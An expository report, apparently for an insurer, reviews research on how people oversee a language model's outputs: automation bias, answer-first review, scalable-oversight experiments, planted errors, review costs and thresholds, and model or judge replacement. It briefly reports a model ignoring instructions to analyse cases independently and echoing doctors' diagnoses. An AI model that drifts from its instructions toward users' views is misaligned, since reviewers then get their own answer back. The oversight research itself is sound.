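The argument for answering first is that people drift towards answers they have been shown. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this drift using more than 7,000 annotations from 410 crowdworkers (people who do short online tasks for pay). The main material was 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Workers chose which of 20 labels applied to each quote, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

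One group saw only the quotes. Three others also saw GPT-4's labels, shown as a line of text, a line of text that mentioned AI, or highlighted options on the form.

Workers took longer with the suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per annotation compared with 54 seconds without them, although an extra question about the quality of the suggestions may explain some of the increase. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident, and they failed simple questions about the task no more often than the others.

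The overlap between the majority's labels and GPT-4's was 40% when workers hadn't seen the model's suggestions and 81–87% when they had. Mentioning AI did little to reduce this effect. The label for people who based their vaccination decision on data went from 4 quotes to 19, enough to change what a health department would conclude about people's motives.

Some of this shift may have been improvement. Workers without suggestions often disagreed with one another, and there were no expert labels to show who was right. The experiment therefore shows that suggestions strongly influence people on ambiguous material, but it does not show how many wrong suggestions they accepted.

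### Why reviewed labels can't test the same model

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of majority labels. Its F1 score was 0.47 against the labels from workers who hadn't seen its suggestions, and 0.79 against the labels from workers who had. GPT-4's labels were the same both times. The score for Llama, an open model from Meta, rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79.

The insurer would make this mistake if it built a test set from complaints that handlers had already reviewed. Any model error the handlers missed would become the "agreed answer". The test would then mark the present model right for repeating the error, and mark a better model wrong for getting the complaint right.

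| Handlers' catch rate | Present model's score (really 96%) | Perfect model's score (really 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96.8% | 99.2% |
| 60% | 97.6% | 98.4% |
| 50% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 33% | 98.7% | 97.3% |

If handlers catch fewer than half of the errors, the present model beats a perfect one. The doctors who checked drafted replies to patients caught only about a third. The table leaves out false alarms, but they would take the same number of marks off both models and wouldn't change which came first.

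The solution is for people to label the test set without seeing any model's answer. That would be a lot of work for 10,000 complaints a month but is manageable for a few hundred test cases, and the same people could label the audit sample.

### Answering before seeing the model's answer

A "cognitive forcing function" is a screen that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. The best-known example asks for the reviewer's own answer first. According to the summary of earlier research in *AI Watchdog* (2026), such measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make one-off decisions. But in an experiment on psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, three of these measures failed to reduce bias, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help most.

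The best recent trial with professionals found no overall advantage either. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American doctors to work through written cases with a customised GPT-4 in one of two ways. One group could use the model from the start. Doctors in the other group first made their own diagnoses using ordinary resources such as Google or medical databases, then pasted their answers into the model and revised them after reading its analysis.

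The doctors who answered first scored 82% on average, and those who started with the model scored 85%. The difference was 3.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6, where negative values favour answering first). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who started with the model scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026).

The trial measured the quality of the diagnoses, not how many of the model's mistakes each group rejected, so it doesn't show that answering first makes people worse at catching errors. The model alone scored 87%, compared with 75% for doctors using ordinary resources, so a doctor who followed it would usually have done better. An insurer whose model is already more accurate than its handlers should still take the result seriously, because making people more independent can also make them reject more right answers.

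Everett and colleagues also found that the model followed the doctors' diagnoses despite instructions to analyse each case before considering them. They later compared 29 cases from each group with the initial diagnoses of doctors who answered first. The model's supposedly independent list included all three of a doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the model had seen them, but in only 3% when it hadn't. A reviewer who types in an answer and asks for a second opinion may therefore get the same answer back. The insurer's pipeline avoids this as long as the model answers first and the software hides its answer until the handler has recorded her own.

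Recording an answer also gives the reviewer something to defend. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis of 206 trials in which 27 people's first answers differed from the AI's. The more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to switch (odds ratio 0.58). That helps when they are right, but a handler who wrongly feels sure that telephone cancellations don't count would also be less likely to change her answer.

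### Arguments for both answers

Showing reviewers the case against the model's answer might be an easier way to keep them open-minded. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias*, in the first of two experiments on scalable oversight, or how people can supervise AI systems with more knowledge than they have.

The researchers recruited 192 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked before giving a final one. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. When the researchers had asked the model these questions directly, it had answered three of each person's four correctly. Half of the participants also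 read AI-written arguments for both answers before questioning the model.

Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from about 56% to 71%, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. People who read both arguments reached 73%, compared with 69% for the others, and the planned tests found no significant benefit from the arguments. Recchia and colleagues also found that people who had read the arguments were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong (p < 0.001). An insurer would hope for this result, but the comparison was unplanned, so it needs repeating.

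The published figures also allow a rough estimate of the catch rate. Each of the 192 participants had one question on which the model's original answer was wrong, and 72 of them (38%) eventually got it right. On the other three questions, participants rejected a right answer about 18% of the time. The 38% overstates how well they caught errors on their own, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model changed its answer during the conversation and supported the correct one. In another 40, people noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. They would have fewer such clues if the model were consistently wrong.

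### Guidelines for checking an answer

The second experiment gave people far more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions each, in the same four fields, over several weeks. For each question, participants stated their confidence in each option, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and stated their confidence again. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes and gave a final answer. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list of AI-written questions to research, such as the exact meaning of a Lojban word.

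The lists of suggested questions didn't help. People who had them gave the right answer 73% of the time, and people without them 74%. In the first wave of 67 participants, those with lists did slightly worse (72% against 74%, p = 0.027), but this difference disappeared in the second wave. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert, so better lists might work.

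More troublingly, after 20 minutes of web research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain several true statements, and a person who confirms those may come to trust the conclusion too. For example, a complaints handler who confirms the payment date and amount in a letter could come to trust the whole letter, even though it contains the wrong clause.

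Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their individual scores varied much more. Two of them got 90% and 88%, better than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others got 50% and 58%. This hints that seeing the model's answer moved the scores of both good and bad researchers closer to the model's own, but the evidence is weak because there were only ten people and no random assignment.

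Asking reviewers to look for weak assumptions may work better than giving them more to research. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports an experiment on AI-assisted writing in which a prompt to examine the assumptions behind the AI's plan reduced overreliance without increasing mental effort. However, participants said a different prompt, which asked "what if" questions, was more helpful for giving the AI feedback. An insurer that chose between two review screens by asking its claims handlers which they preferred might therefore pick the less effective one.

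### Making corrections easy

BCG recommends a simple button for reporting errors, on the reasonable theory that people report less when reporting takes work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this idea in *Bias in the Loop*. They asked 2,784 Prolific workers in the US to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from ten company reports. On each screen, workers saw a table and a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had actually chosen the figures themselves, without AI, to control the errors.

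They varied three things at random:

- The figures for the first three tables were either all right or all wrong.
- Workers who rejected a figure either had to type in the correct one or could simply move on.
- Half of the workers could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. Workers who had to type in a correction rejected fewer figures and accepted more of the wrong ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this result as evidence of automation bias.

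But those workers also raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%, p = 0.028). The difference in accuracy disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for workers' characteristics and the time they took. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have made people more willing to accept a figure without making them worse at telling correct figures from incorrect ones.

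Whether the insurer should want this depends on how common errors are. Most of the figures in the experiment were wrong, but errors are much rarer at the insurer. Among 10,000 complaints there, lowering the catch rate by one percentage point leaves four more errors uncorrected, while lowering the false alarm rate by one point leaves 96 more right answers unchanged. A little friction could therefore reduce the total number of wrong answers, though not necessarily the harm they do.

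Beck and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having one group judge the outputs and another correct any that the first group rejects. The second group could also restore correct answers that the first had rejected, so the insurer could make rejection easy without turning many correct answers into wrong ones.

Workers who began with three wrong figures were no better at catching later errors than those who began with three right ones. A short warm-up with obvious mistakes is therefore unlikely to make handlers more alert for the rest of the morning.

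### Showing the source and marking doubtful passages

All the workers in that experiment had the source in front of them, with the rules for choosing a figure at the bottom of the screen. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category of emissions. They caught 31% of figures that were in the table but broke one of the rules. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two methods of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of workers accepted it.

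Putting the source beside the output seems to help reviewers catch errors they can find by comparing two numbers, like a cancellation date of 28 March instead of 18 March. It helps much less with the £25 fee in clause 9.2, where the handler has to realise that a third-year customer doesn't owe it. Beck and colleagues had no group without the table, so they can't say how much the source helped, even with the simple errors.

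Explanations from the model have a similar limit. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. A link that opens the policy record at the cancellation date makes checking that easy, but three paragraphs on why the model chose "delay" probably don't.

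Some tools already find the evidence for the reviewer. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes one for scientists who extract data from papers. For each value, it can retrieve the three paragraphs that best match the model's answer and put the matching words in bold. This saves searching, but a paragraph can share words with an answer without supporting it. For example, a letter that misapplied clause 9.2 would still match the clause's wording very well.

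Highlighting can make people less critical. In *HoT* (2025), people checked a model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with or without highlights that linked the answer to facts in the question. The highlights made checking faster, but they also made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

Another option is to highlight the passages the model is least sure about. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring uncertainty within a text, warns that readers may assume that unhighlighted text has been checked. The warning is not based on a test of how readers behave. The method is weakest when a model repeats the same false claim every time, so the worst mistakes may not be highlighted. Expressing doubt in words has some support. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), earlier research found that people were less likely to accept wrong answers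 that began with something like "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depended on the phrasing.

Reading order also matters. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 Prolific workers four Amazon products, each with an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves. The summaries influenced opinions more when people read them first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries and often underestimated how much the summaries had swayed them.

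These were opinions about dog leads and bin bags, with no right answer, so the experiment can't show that reading the source first catches errors. But it supports changing the insurer's screen to show the customer's email by itself and reveal the drafted reply once the handler has scrolled to the end. This would take less time than making her write an answer first, and might help her notice omissions such as the £12 bank charge.

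### Planting known errors

Planting known errors in a reviewer's queue shows how attentive she is, but there is little evidence that it makes her more attentive. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), thirty people assessed each of 120 pairs of texts for invented or contradictory statements, and each person also saw one example with a very obvious invented statement. The researchers discarded the judgements of everyone who missed it, about a third of the total, which left 19 to 22 per pair.

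Planted errors don't measure false alarms. In a separate exercise in the same paper, people marked the exact words they thought were wrong. Experts examined a sample of the marked passages and found no error in slightly over half. The researchers suspect that people marked a statement as wrong when they couldn't quickly find it in a long source. To measure false alarms, the insurer would also need to plant difficult but correct answers.

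It would also need many planted errors, since even the 50 in the staff experiment suggested earlier give only a rough catch rate. That is enough to spot someone who has stopped reading, but not to rank handlers or decide bonuses.

Choosing which errors to plant is harder than counting them. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) used 100 planted errors to test AI systems that review research papers, and acknowledges that they may not resemble the errors in real papers. They were spread evenly over several categories, but the real mix is unknown, and the kinds that are hardest to catch could be the most common. All the systems struggled with omissions. An insurer that planted only wrong dates would likewise overestimate how many errors its handlers catch. It should take its planted errors from past audits, in roughly the proportions they occurred, and include letters that leave something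 out.

### Limiting workload and paying for accuracy

Nearly everyone who writes about oversight recommends giving reviewers more time. The evidence that workload matters is indirect but consistent. Recchia and colleagues cite a systematic review that found mental load worsens automation bias, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) says people are especially prone to skip independent checks under such load. No organisation seems to have run a trial that capped the number of outputs per reviewer and measured the effect on the share of errors caught.

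In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues found that slower workers missed fewer errors but raised more false alarms, after adjusting for other differences. The simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. Workers chose their own pace, so careful people may simply have worked more slowly. In the second wave of the freelancer experiment, Recchia and colleagues explicitly allowed people to spend longer than 20 minutes on a question, but few did. Removing a time limit may achieve little if reviewers already think they have finished.

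The insurer could run the missing trial itself by randomly assigning handlers to check the same old complaints at either 2 minutes 15 seconds or six minutes each. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 70%, it would need about 350 decisions on wrong answers at each pace. If each handler checked 50 known errors, each group would need at least seven handlers, and probably several more because handlers differ in how many errors they catch.

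Studies have tested paying for accuracy more directly, with disappointing results. The bonus in *Bias in the Loop* had no meaningful effect on accuracy, but it was small and only one worker in ten could win it, so better pay might still have an effect. In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues told half the participants about a possible £6 bonus and found no effect on accuracy. They would pay it only if GPT-3.5 became at least ten percentage points more accurate by imitating the participant's questioning, and nobody achieved that.

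The freelancers had a much stronger incentive. In the second wave, they earned an extra $15 for each correct answer, on top of $17.50 per question. The group without research lists got 74% right in both waves. The instructions changed at the same time, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the bonus, but people in the second wave still became more confident in wrong answers after research. Money can't help much when people are already trying and don't know what they are missing. A bonus might do more for a bored employee who knows the policy terms well, though none of these experiments included such people.

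### Choosing reviewers

In *Bias in the Loop*, workers' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than any demographic characteristic. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with more negative views caught more errors and were more accurate overall. Workers who did the task without answering these questions performed much like those with favourable views, so an employer who hires without asking about attitudes to AI may get fairly trusting reviewers.

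Hiring only sceptics on this evidence would be a mistake. The researchers didn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results. The sceptics also rejected more correct figures. That did little to hurt their results in the experiment, but their readiness to reject figures could do more harm than good at the insurer, where errors are rare. It is safer to hire people with a mixture of views, as Beck and colleagues recommend.

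Knowledge of the work is probably a better criterion. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares studies that looked for automation bias. The four that found none all involved experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs. Many of the studies that found it used crowdworkers judging things they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. There are few studies, and those that found bias often asked people to predict the future, which is harder than checking a file. Expertise is no guarantee either, as the doctors who checked drafted replies show. But the 31% catch rate for broken rules suggests that a good screen won't make up for a reviewer's failure to understand clause 9.2.

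### Which measures have support

None of these measures has strong evidence from people who review a language model's outputs as part of their job. The table gives the best evidence for each.

| Measure | What the evidence supports | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling test sets without seeing the model's answers | Strong support, because suggestions pull labels towards the model | Crowdworkers |
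| Answering first in routine review | Mixed results, with no overall gain in diagnosis | Doctors in the diagnosis trial |
| Reading arguments for both answers | No overall gain, but a possible one when the model is wrong | Crowdworkers |
| AI-written research questions | No gain | Freelancers without specialist knowledge |
| Making rejection easy | More errors caught, but more false alarms | Crowdworkers checking a simulated AI |
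| Reading the source before the output | Less influence from an AI summary, with no test of errors caught | Crowdworkers giving opinions on products |
| Planting known errors | Useful for measuring attention, with little evidence that it improves it | Paid or volunteer annotators |
| Limiting workload | Indirect support only, with no trial of a limit | Various groups in earlier research |
| Paying for accuracy | No consistent gain | Crowdworkers and freelancers |
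| Choosing sceptical reviewers | More errors caught, but more false alarms | Crowdworkers |
| Separate people for judging and correcting | Advice alone | Nobody |

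## Whether checking can be separated from decisions on cost and suppliers

Most ways of improving review take more of the reviewers' time, and managers decide how much of that time to pay for. Managers also choose the model, which affects the mistakes reviewers have to find. An organisation could still try to leave quality to analysts, and money and contracts to managers.

### Arguments for and against keeping them apart

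Checking outputs and making decisions on cost and suppliers need different skills. A complaints handler who knows that clause 9.2 doesn't apply to a third-year customer may not know how to negotiate a supplier's price. Cost control has also become a specialism. According to CIO Dive, 58% of businesses in a 2026 survey named AI cost management as the skill they most wanted in the teams that oversee technology spending.

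Separation protects reviewers from pressure to save money. A reviewer who has to stay within a budget has a reason to accept doubtful answers, which is why Mitchell and colleagues say that nobody who benefits from approving an output should review it. Separation also makes blame easier to assign. If one person sets the budget and another reports the error rate, the board can see whether errors rose after a budget cut. Someone who did both jobs could hide a rise in errors by shrinking the audit sample.

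The argument against separating checking from decisions on cost and suppliers is that each affects the other. A manager who buys a cheaper model changes which complaints the pipeline gets wrong and how many fall below the confidence threshold. An analyst who raises the threshold may double the reviewers' hours without requesting more money. Even a ruling that telephone cancellations count affects how much the insurer refunds.

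Volume causes the same problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity doesn't grow when machines produce more work. It says that even a careful reviewer may skim, deciding that a full check isn't worth the effort when the consequences of a missed fault feel remote. A manager who doubles the number of complaints in the pipeline without hiring anyone therefore changes, intentionally or not, how reviewers check.

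Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different tasks. A reviewer doesn't need to know the budget to decide whether a letter is wrong or to measure the error rate, and knowing it can only distort her judgement. She does need to know it to set the threshold, the pace of review and the choice of model, because each of these affects both the bill and the number of errors.

### What budget management covers

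The most visible cost is the supplier's price per token. Suppose the insurer's supplier charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If the prompt and a complaint come to 3,000 tokens and the answer to 100, each complaint costs 0.7 cents, and a month's 10,000 complaints cost $70. If the model wrote out its reasoning first and produced 1,000 tokens per complaint, the monthly bill would be $160.

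Managers can also set spending limits. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' AI use by June 2026. Uber's limit was $1,500 per employee per month, according to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026). Apple lowered its cap in November, according to *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap* (Tilo, 2026). These caps apply to tools that employees use themselves. A hard cap on a pipeline would be riskier, because if the money ran out on the 25th, staff would have to handle the rest of the month's complaints by hand.

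Sending easy cases to a cheaper model can also save money. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a design in which a small model answers first, a larger one takes over if that answer is probably wrong, and a person decides if the system is still too uncertain. If a model at a tenth of the price handled 7,000 of the insurer's complaints, the insurer would save about $44 a month, the cost of 22 human checks at $2 each. But the analyst would have to test two models and set a separate threshold for each one's confidence scores.

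Somebody also has to decide which department pays. Microsoft advises customers to tag their use of its AI service by cost centre and application so they can charge token costs to business units. *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026) describes a leaked memo saying that Accenture would pay centrally for $29 of Claude use per person per month and charge the rest to project budgets. Accenture denies having set a firm limit.

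How the insurer charges costs to departments matters for oversight when the model and the reviewers are in different budgets. If the IT department pays for the model and the complaints department pays the handlers, IT can cut its own bill by choosing a cheaper model and leave the complaints department to deal with the extra errors. The FinOps Foundation's *FinOps for AI Overview* recommends tracking the cost per successful outcome, which would reveal this shift in costs if the insurer included reviewers' wages. A six-minute check at $20 an hour costs $2, so selective review of 1,000 complaints costs $2,000 a month. The model costs $70, about 3% of the combined bill.

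### Who manages AI spending, and whether costs bind

The most detailed survey of who does this work is *State of FinOps 2026*, from the FinOps Foundation, an association for people who manage technology spending. FinOps is short for financial operations. Only 693 of the survey's 1,192 respondents answered the question about managing AI spending. Of those, 98% said they did, up from 31% two years earlier. The respondents already managed technology spending, so the 98% doesn't describe companies in general.

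Cost control and technical work are less separate in these organisations than the job titles imply. The FinOps team reports to the chief technology or information officer in 78% of cases, and to the chief financial officer in only 8%. An executive responsible for both the AI system and its bill can weigh one against the other, but may also be tempted to save money on checks that would reveal the system's faults.

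FinOps teams can also influence the choice of supplier. Of the teams that work with senior executives, 47% have a say in choosing the cloud provider. The share is much lower among teams that deal only with directors, but the foundation gives two different figures for it, 8% in the summary and 16% later on.

Only 28% of respondents were beginning to include labour costs or planned to. Most therefore probably leave out reviewers' wages, by far the insurer's largest cost. Respondents also had trouble seeing AI costs and assigning them to business units. Members of a FinOps Foundation working group said models bought directly from their makers were the hardest to manage, because developers buy access themselves and the bills don't show what the access was for.

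In McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, Tinkoff and colleagues found that one in five respondents said their organisation was limiting AI use because of operating costs. About one in ten reported limits on chatbots, and similar shares reported limits on agents and on coding tools. In insurance, 13% reported cost-related limits of any kind, but that figure is based on only 42 people.

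These results seem to conflict with what Pan and colleagues heard in 2025 from teams with deployed systems. Those teams chose expensive models because they considered the cost of running them negligible compared with the cost of experts such as doctors and senior engineers. Timing is part of the explanation, since Michael Chui of McKinsey says that token use has grown faster than prices have fallen. McKinsey also asked about whole organisations, including programmers whose coding agents use tokens all day, whereas the 2025 teams were comparing a particular system with the people whose time it saved. Even then, one team with a very large volume of work had adapted an open model to run on its company's hardware because commercial models cost too much.

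The insurer's pipeline, which makes one short call per complaint, is much closer to the typical 2025 case. Any large saving would have to come from cutting the reviewers' hours, which directly reduces checking.

### The price of catching one more error

Selective review costs $2,000 a month. If reviewers see 240 of the 400 errors and notice 70% of those, they catch 168, at about $12 each. Full review costs the insurer $20,000 a month, or $18,000 more. If reviewers still notice 70% of errors, they catch 280, and catching each of the 112 extra errors costs about $160. If the extra volume makes them less attentive and they notice only 50%, they catch 200, and catching each of the 32 extra errors costs about $560.

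Both figures overstate the benefit of full review, because they ignore the right answers that reviewers change to wrong ones. At a false alarm rate of 1%, this happens to 96 answers under full review and about eight under selective review. With a 70% catch rate, full review then leaves 216 wrong answers and selective review 240, so the extra $18,000 removes only 24 wrong answers, at $750 each. With a 50% catch rate, full review leaves 296, and the insurer would pay more than for selective review and end up with more wrong answers.

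The insurer can also review more than a tenth of its complaints without reviewing them all. The next table uses the earlier bell-curve assumptions, with a confidence score that puts 60% of the errors in the most doubtful tenth. It keeps the catch rate at 70% and leaves out false alarms.

| Complaints reviewed | Monthly cost | Errors caught | Cost of each extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $1,000 | 122 | $8 |
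| 1,000 | $2,000 | 168 | $22 |
| 2,000 | $4,000 | 215 | $43 |
| 5,000 | $10,000 | 265 | $120 |
| 10,000 | $20,000 | 280 | $670 |

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that returns diminish, and the cost rises as it does here, whenever reviewers start with the cases where a check is expected to save the most.

An analyst can draw up such a table from a labelled sample, but a manager has to choose a row by deciding whether catching one more error is worth $43 or $120. She can't make that decision sensibly without the analyst's figures. She also needs to know that the $2 cost of a check depends on the pace she sets. At 2 minutes 15 seconds per check, the cost falls to 75 cents, and full review would cost $7,500. The catch rate would probably be lower at that pace, but nobody has measured by how much.

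### Turning money and harm into a threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a threshold from the two costs:

threshold = 1 − (cost of a check / cost of an error)

If a check costs $2 and an error costs $50, reviewers should see every answer that has less than a 96% chance of being right. The formula assumes that the confidence scores are accurate and that an answer is always right once a person has dealt with it. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* adds the expected cost of the reviewer's own mistakes. Suppose r is the chance that an answer is wrong, H the catch rate, F the false alarm rate and L the cost of any wrong answer. Then a check is worth its price if

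r·H·L − (1 − r)·F·L > cost of the check.

The table compares the two calculations for a $2 check.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold with perfect reviewers | Threshold if they catch 70% and spoil 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 90% | 85% |
| $50 | 96% | 93% |
| $200 | 99% | 97% |

Less effective reviewers should see fewer cases, because each check achieves less. The cost of an error has an even bigger effect on how many cases should be reviewed, and it is the hardest figure to agree on.

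Bachar and colleagues show one way that companies compare the cost of a check with the cost of a missed error. They multiplied reviewers' time by their hourly pay, and estimated the future business lost when customers leave because of an error. On their figures, a check cost about 64% as much as a missed error. This method would work badly for the insurer, because a customer who never learns that she was owed £46 won't leave over it, and the insurer keeps her money. The method would therefore put the cost of a missed refund at almost nothing, and the resulting threshold would send almost no such cases to a reviewer.

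Someone therefore has to decide how much the customer's loss should count, and that is a judgement about harm as well as money. The harm also depends on the mistake. A wrong "refund possible" wastes a few minutes of a colleague's time, while a wrong "no refund" can leave a customer out of pocket. A single threshold can't reflect this difference, so the insurer should probably set a stricter one for "no refund" answers.

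Analysts can do some of this work without a manager. Bachar and colleagues found that the same methods of estimating confidence did best when the ratio of costs changed, so an analyst can choose the method before anyone has agreed on the cost of an error. The order in which cases go to reviewers is harder to separate from decisions on cost. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the order should depend on the chance of an error, how much harm it would do, whether a reviewer can do anything about it and what the check costs. In its tests, with reviewers able to see 20% of outputs, ranking by risk alone did almost as well on one measure as ranking by the value of a review. Ranking by the value of a review did better on another measure, but that result depends on assumptions about which types of error people can act on.

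### What a new model does to prompts and tests

Managers change models to save money or because a supplier withdraws one. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), who work for the customer-service software company Verint, say in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* that this happens to them about once a year and affects every product built on the old model.

Some of the teams in the 2025 interviews kept old models running because newer ones broke their workflows. Their prompts and tests had come to depend on how a particular model behaved. Pan and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends fixes to engineers who keep software services running. Keeping the old model avoids sudden failures, but the team then has to maintain two models, and it can't keep using the old one once the supplier withdraws it.

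Studies of moving prompts between models have reached different conclusions:

- *Prompt Migration* (2025), about an enterprise search product, quotes OpenAI's warning that existing prompts might not work immediately with GPT-4.1, because it followed instructions more literally than earlier models.
- *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites earlier research in which the best prompt templates didn't carry over, even within one family of models.
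- In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 moves of a tuned prompt to another model improved its results on chess puzzles, 16 made them worse and two made no difference.
- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved tuned prompts among 11 models on a test of logical inference, and accuracy fell by an average of 1.4%.
- *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) found that shortened prompts usually worked on other models, but one failed on all five of the others.

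The effect seems to be small on average, but it varies a great deal between pairs of models. An insurer has only one pair to consider, so the average is little help and the insurer has to test its own prompt.

A model with a better average score can also make new errors. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave 900 questions and instructions to three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, repeating each one 50 times per model. They compared each pair of models on three benchmarks. In six of the nine comparisons, the newer model had a higher average score but was reliably worse on 4.4–8.3% of items. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models' answers vary, so the share would probably be lower for complaint sorting. But if a new model missorted even 1% of the insurer's complaints that the old model had sorted correctly, that would be 100 new errors a month,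 and reviewers used to the old model's mistakes might not expect them.

Repeated runs are needed to identify reliably which items have become worse. In a simulated test with one run per model, 175 items went from right to wrong, but only 87 of these were reliably worse over 50 runs. The single run also missed more than half of the 202 items that had actually become worse.

Some of the decline was in format. When Xu and Wu moved from GPT-5.5 to Sol, the score on following instructions fell by 3.9 percentage points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when they ignored small differences in layout. A person reading the output might not notice such a change, but the insurer's software could reject the answer. The average number of tokens per request rose by 36% on the instruction-following benchmark and fell by 12% on graduate-level knowledge questions, so a manager who compares only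 the price per token could badly misjudge the bill.

### What it does to thresholds and judges

A threshold set for one model may be useless for another. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as loan approvals. They told each model how accurate its prediction was likely to be, then asked whether to act on it or pass the decision to a person. GPT-5-nano tended to involve a person unless the accuracy was above about 91%, while the threshold for GPT-5-mini, from the same family, was about 53%. A manager who replaced one with the other would unknowingly change how often a person was involved.

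Instructions helped only partly. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer cost four times as much as asking a person, the share of decisions that minimised cost rose from 65% to 76%, and to 87% when they also let the model reason for longer. These are small models, and larger ones may respond better.

The insurer avoids some of this by having software apply the threshold, but the new model's confidence scores may still be higher than the old model's. If only 300 complaints a month then fall below the old threshold instead of 1,000, the review bill drops from $2,000 to $600, but this apparent saving lets many of the errors go into use without review. High confidence does not guarantee that such errors are rare. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared models before and after updates on six benchmarks and found that no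 single signal, including confidence, consistently identified the cases on which the updated model did worse.

Changing the model used as a judge causes similar problems. Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of several models score the same research proposals in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. One new version gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, although it wrote specific comments on each. In another model family, the new version was more lenient than the old one, so managers can't assume that a newer judge will be stricter.

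Zhang and Yang suggest a check of about 200 calls on known cases before switching to a new judge. If the new judge gives most cases the same score, or doesn't separate good cases from bad ones, the team shouldn't use it. If its ranking of cases differs from the old judge's by more than the ordinary variation between runs, the team should rescore everything or keep the old judge. If the scores have only moved up or down, adjusting them is enough. But the check can understate the problem. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge, 12.5% of the known cases switched between pass and fail, but in a larger pool 33% did. Adjusting the scores reduced the 33% to 19%.

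### One switch from start to finish

Verint's replacement of Claude 3 Haiku shows how decisions about cost and quality can alternate. The model answered questions in a customer-support system that handles about 5.3 million chats a month. Before testing quality, the company ruled out many candidate models that failed its checks on bias, privacy, licensing, running costs or availability in its customers' regions, so it never measured how well those models answered.

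The team then tested the remaining 11 models. Two couldn't reliably produce the required format, and a third couldn't until the team added examples to the prompt. Three more didn't clearly improve on the old model's answers, and one was too slow. Of the five left, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the best estimated accuracy, but the company chose Qwen3-32B as its main model because it was cheaper and, unlike Claude 4.5 Haiku, available everywhere. On the company's own questions, Qwen3-32B beat the old model by an estimated 9.8 percentage points and Claude 4.5 Haiku beat it by 12.8, but the difference between these gains was well within the margin of error.

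Casey and colleagues also had people grade a sample of answers to test how reliable automatic scoring was. On the company's questions, the best automatic judge accepted about 38% of the answers that people considered wrong. The team allowed for this error rate when comparing models, but the people choosing the supplier could easily have missed it if they had only asked for a score. The old prompt worked surprisingly well on the new models, and neither manual nor automatic rewriting produced a clearly better prompt.

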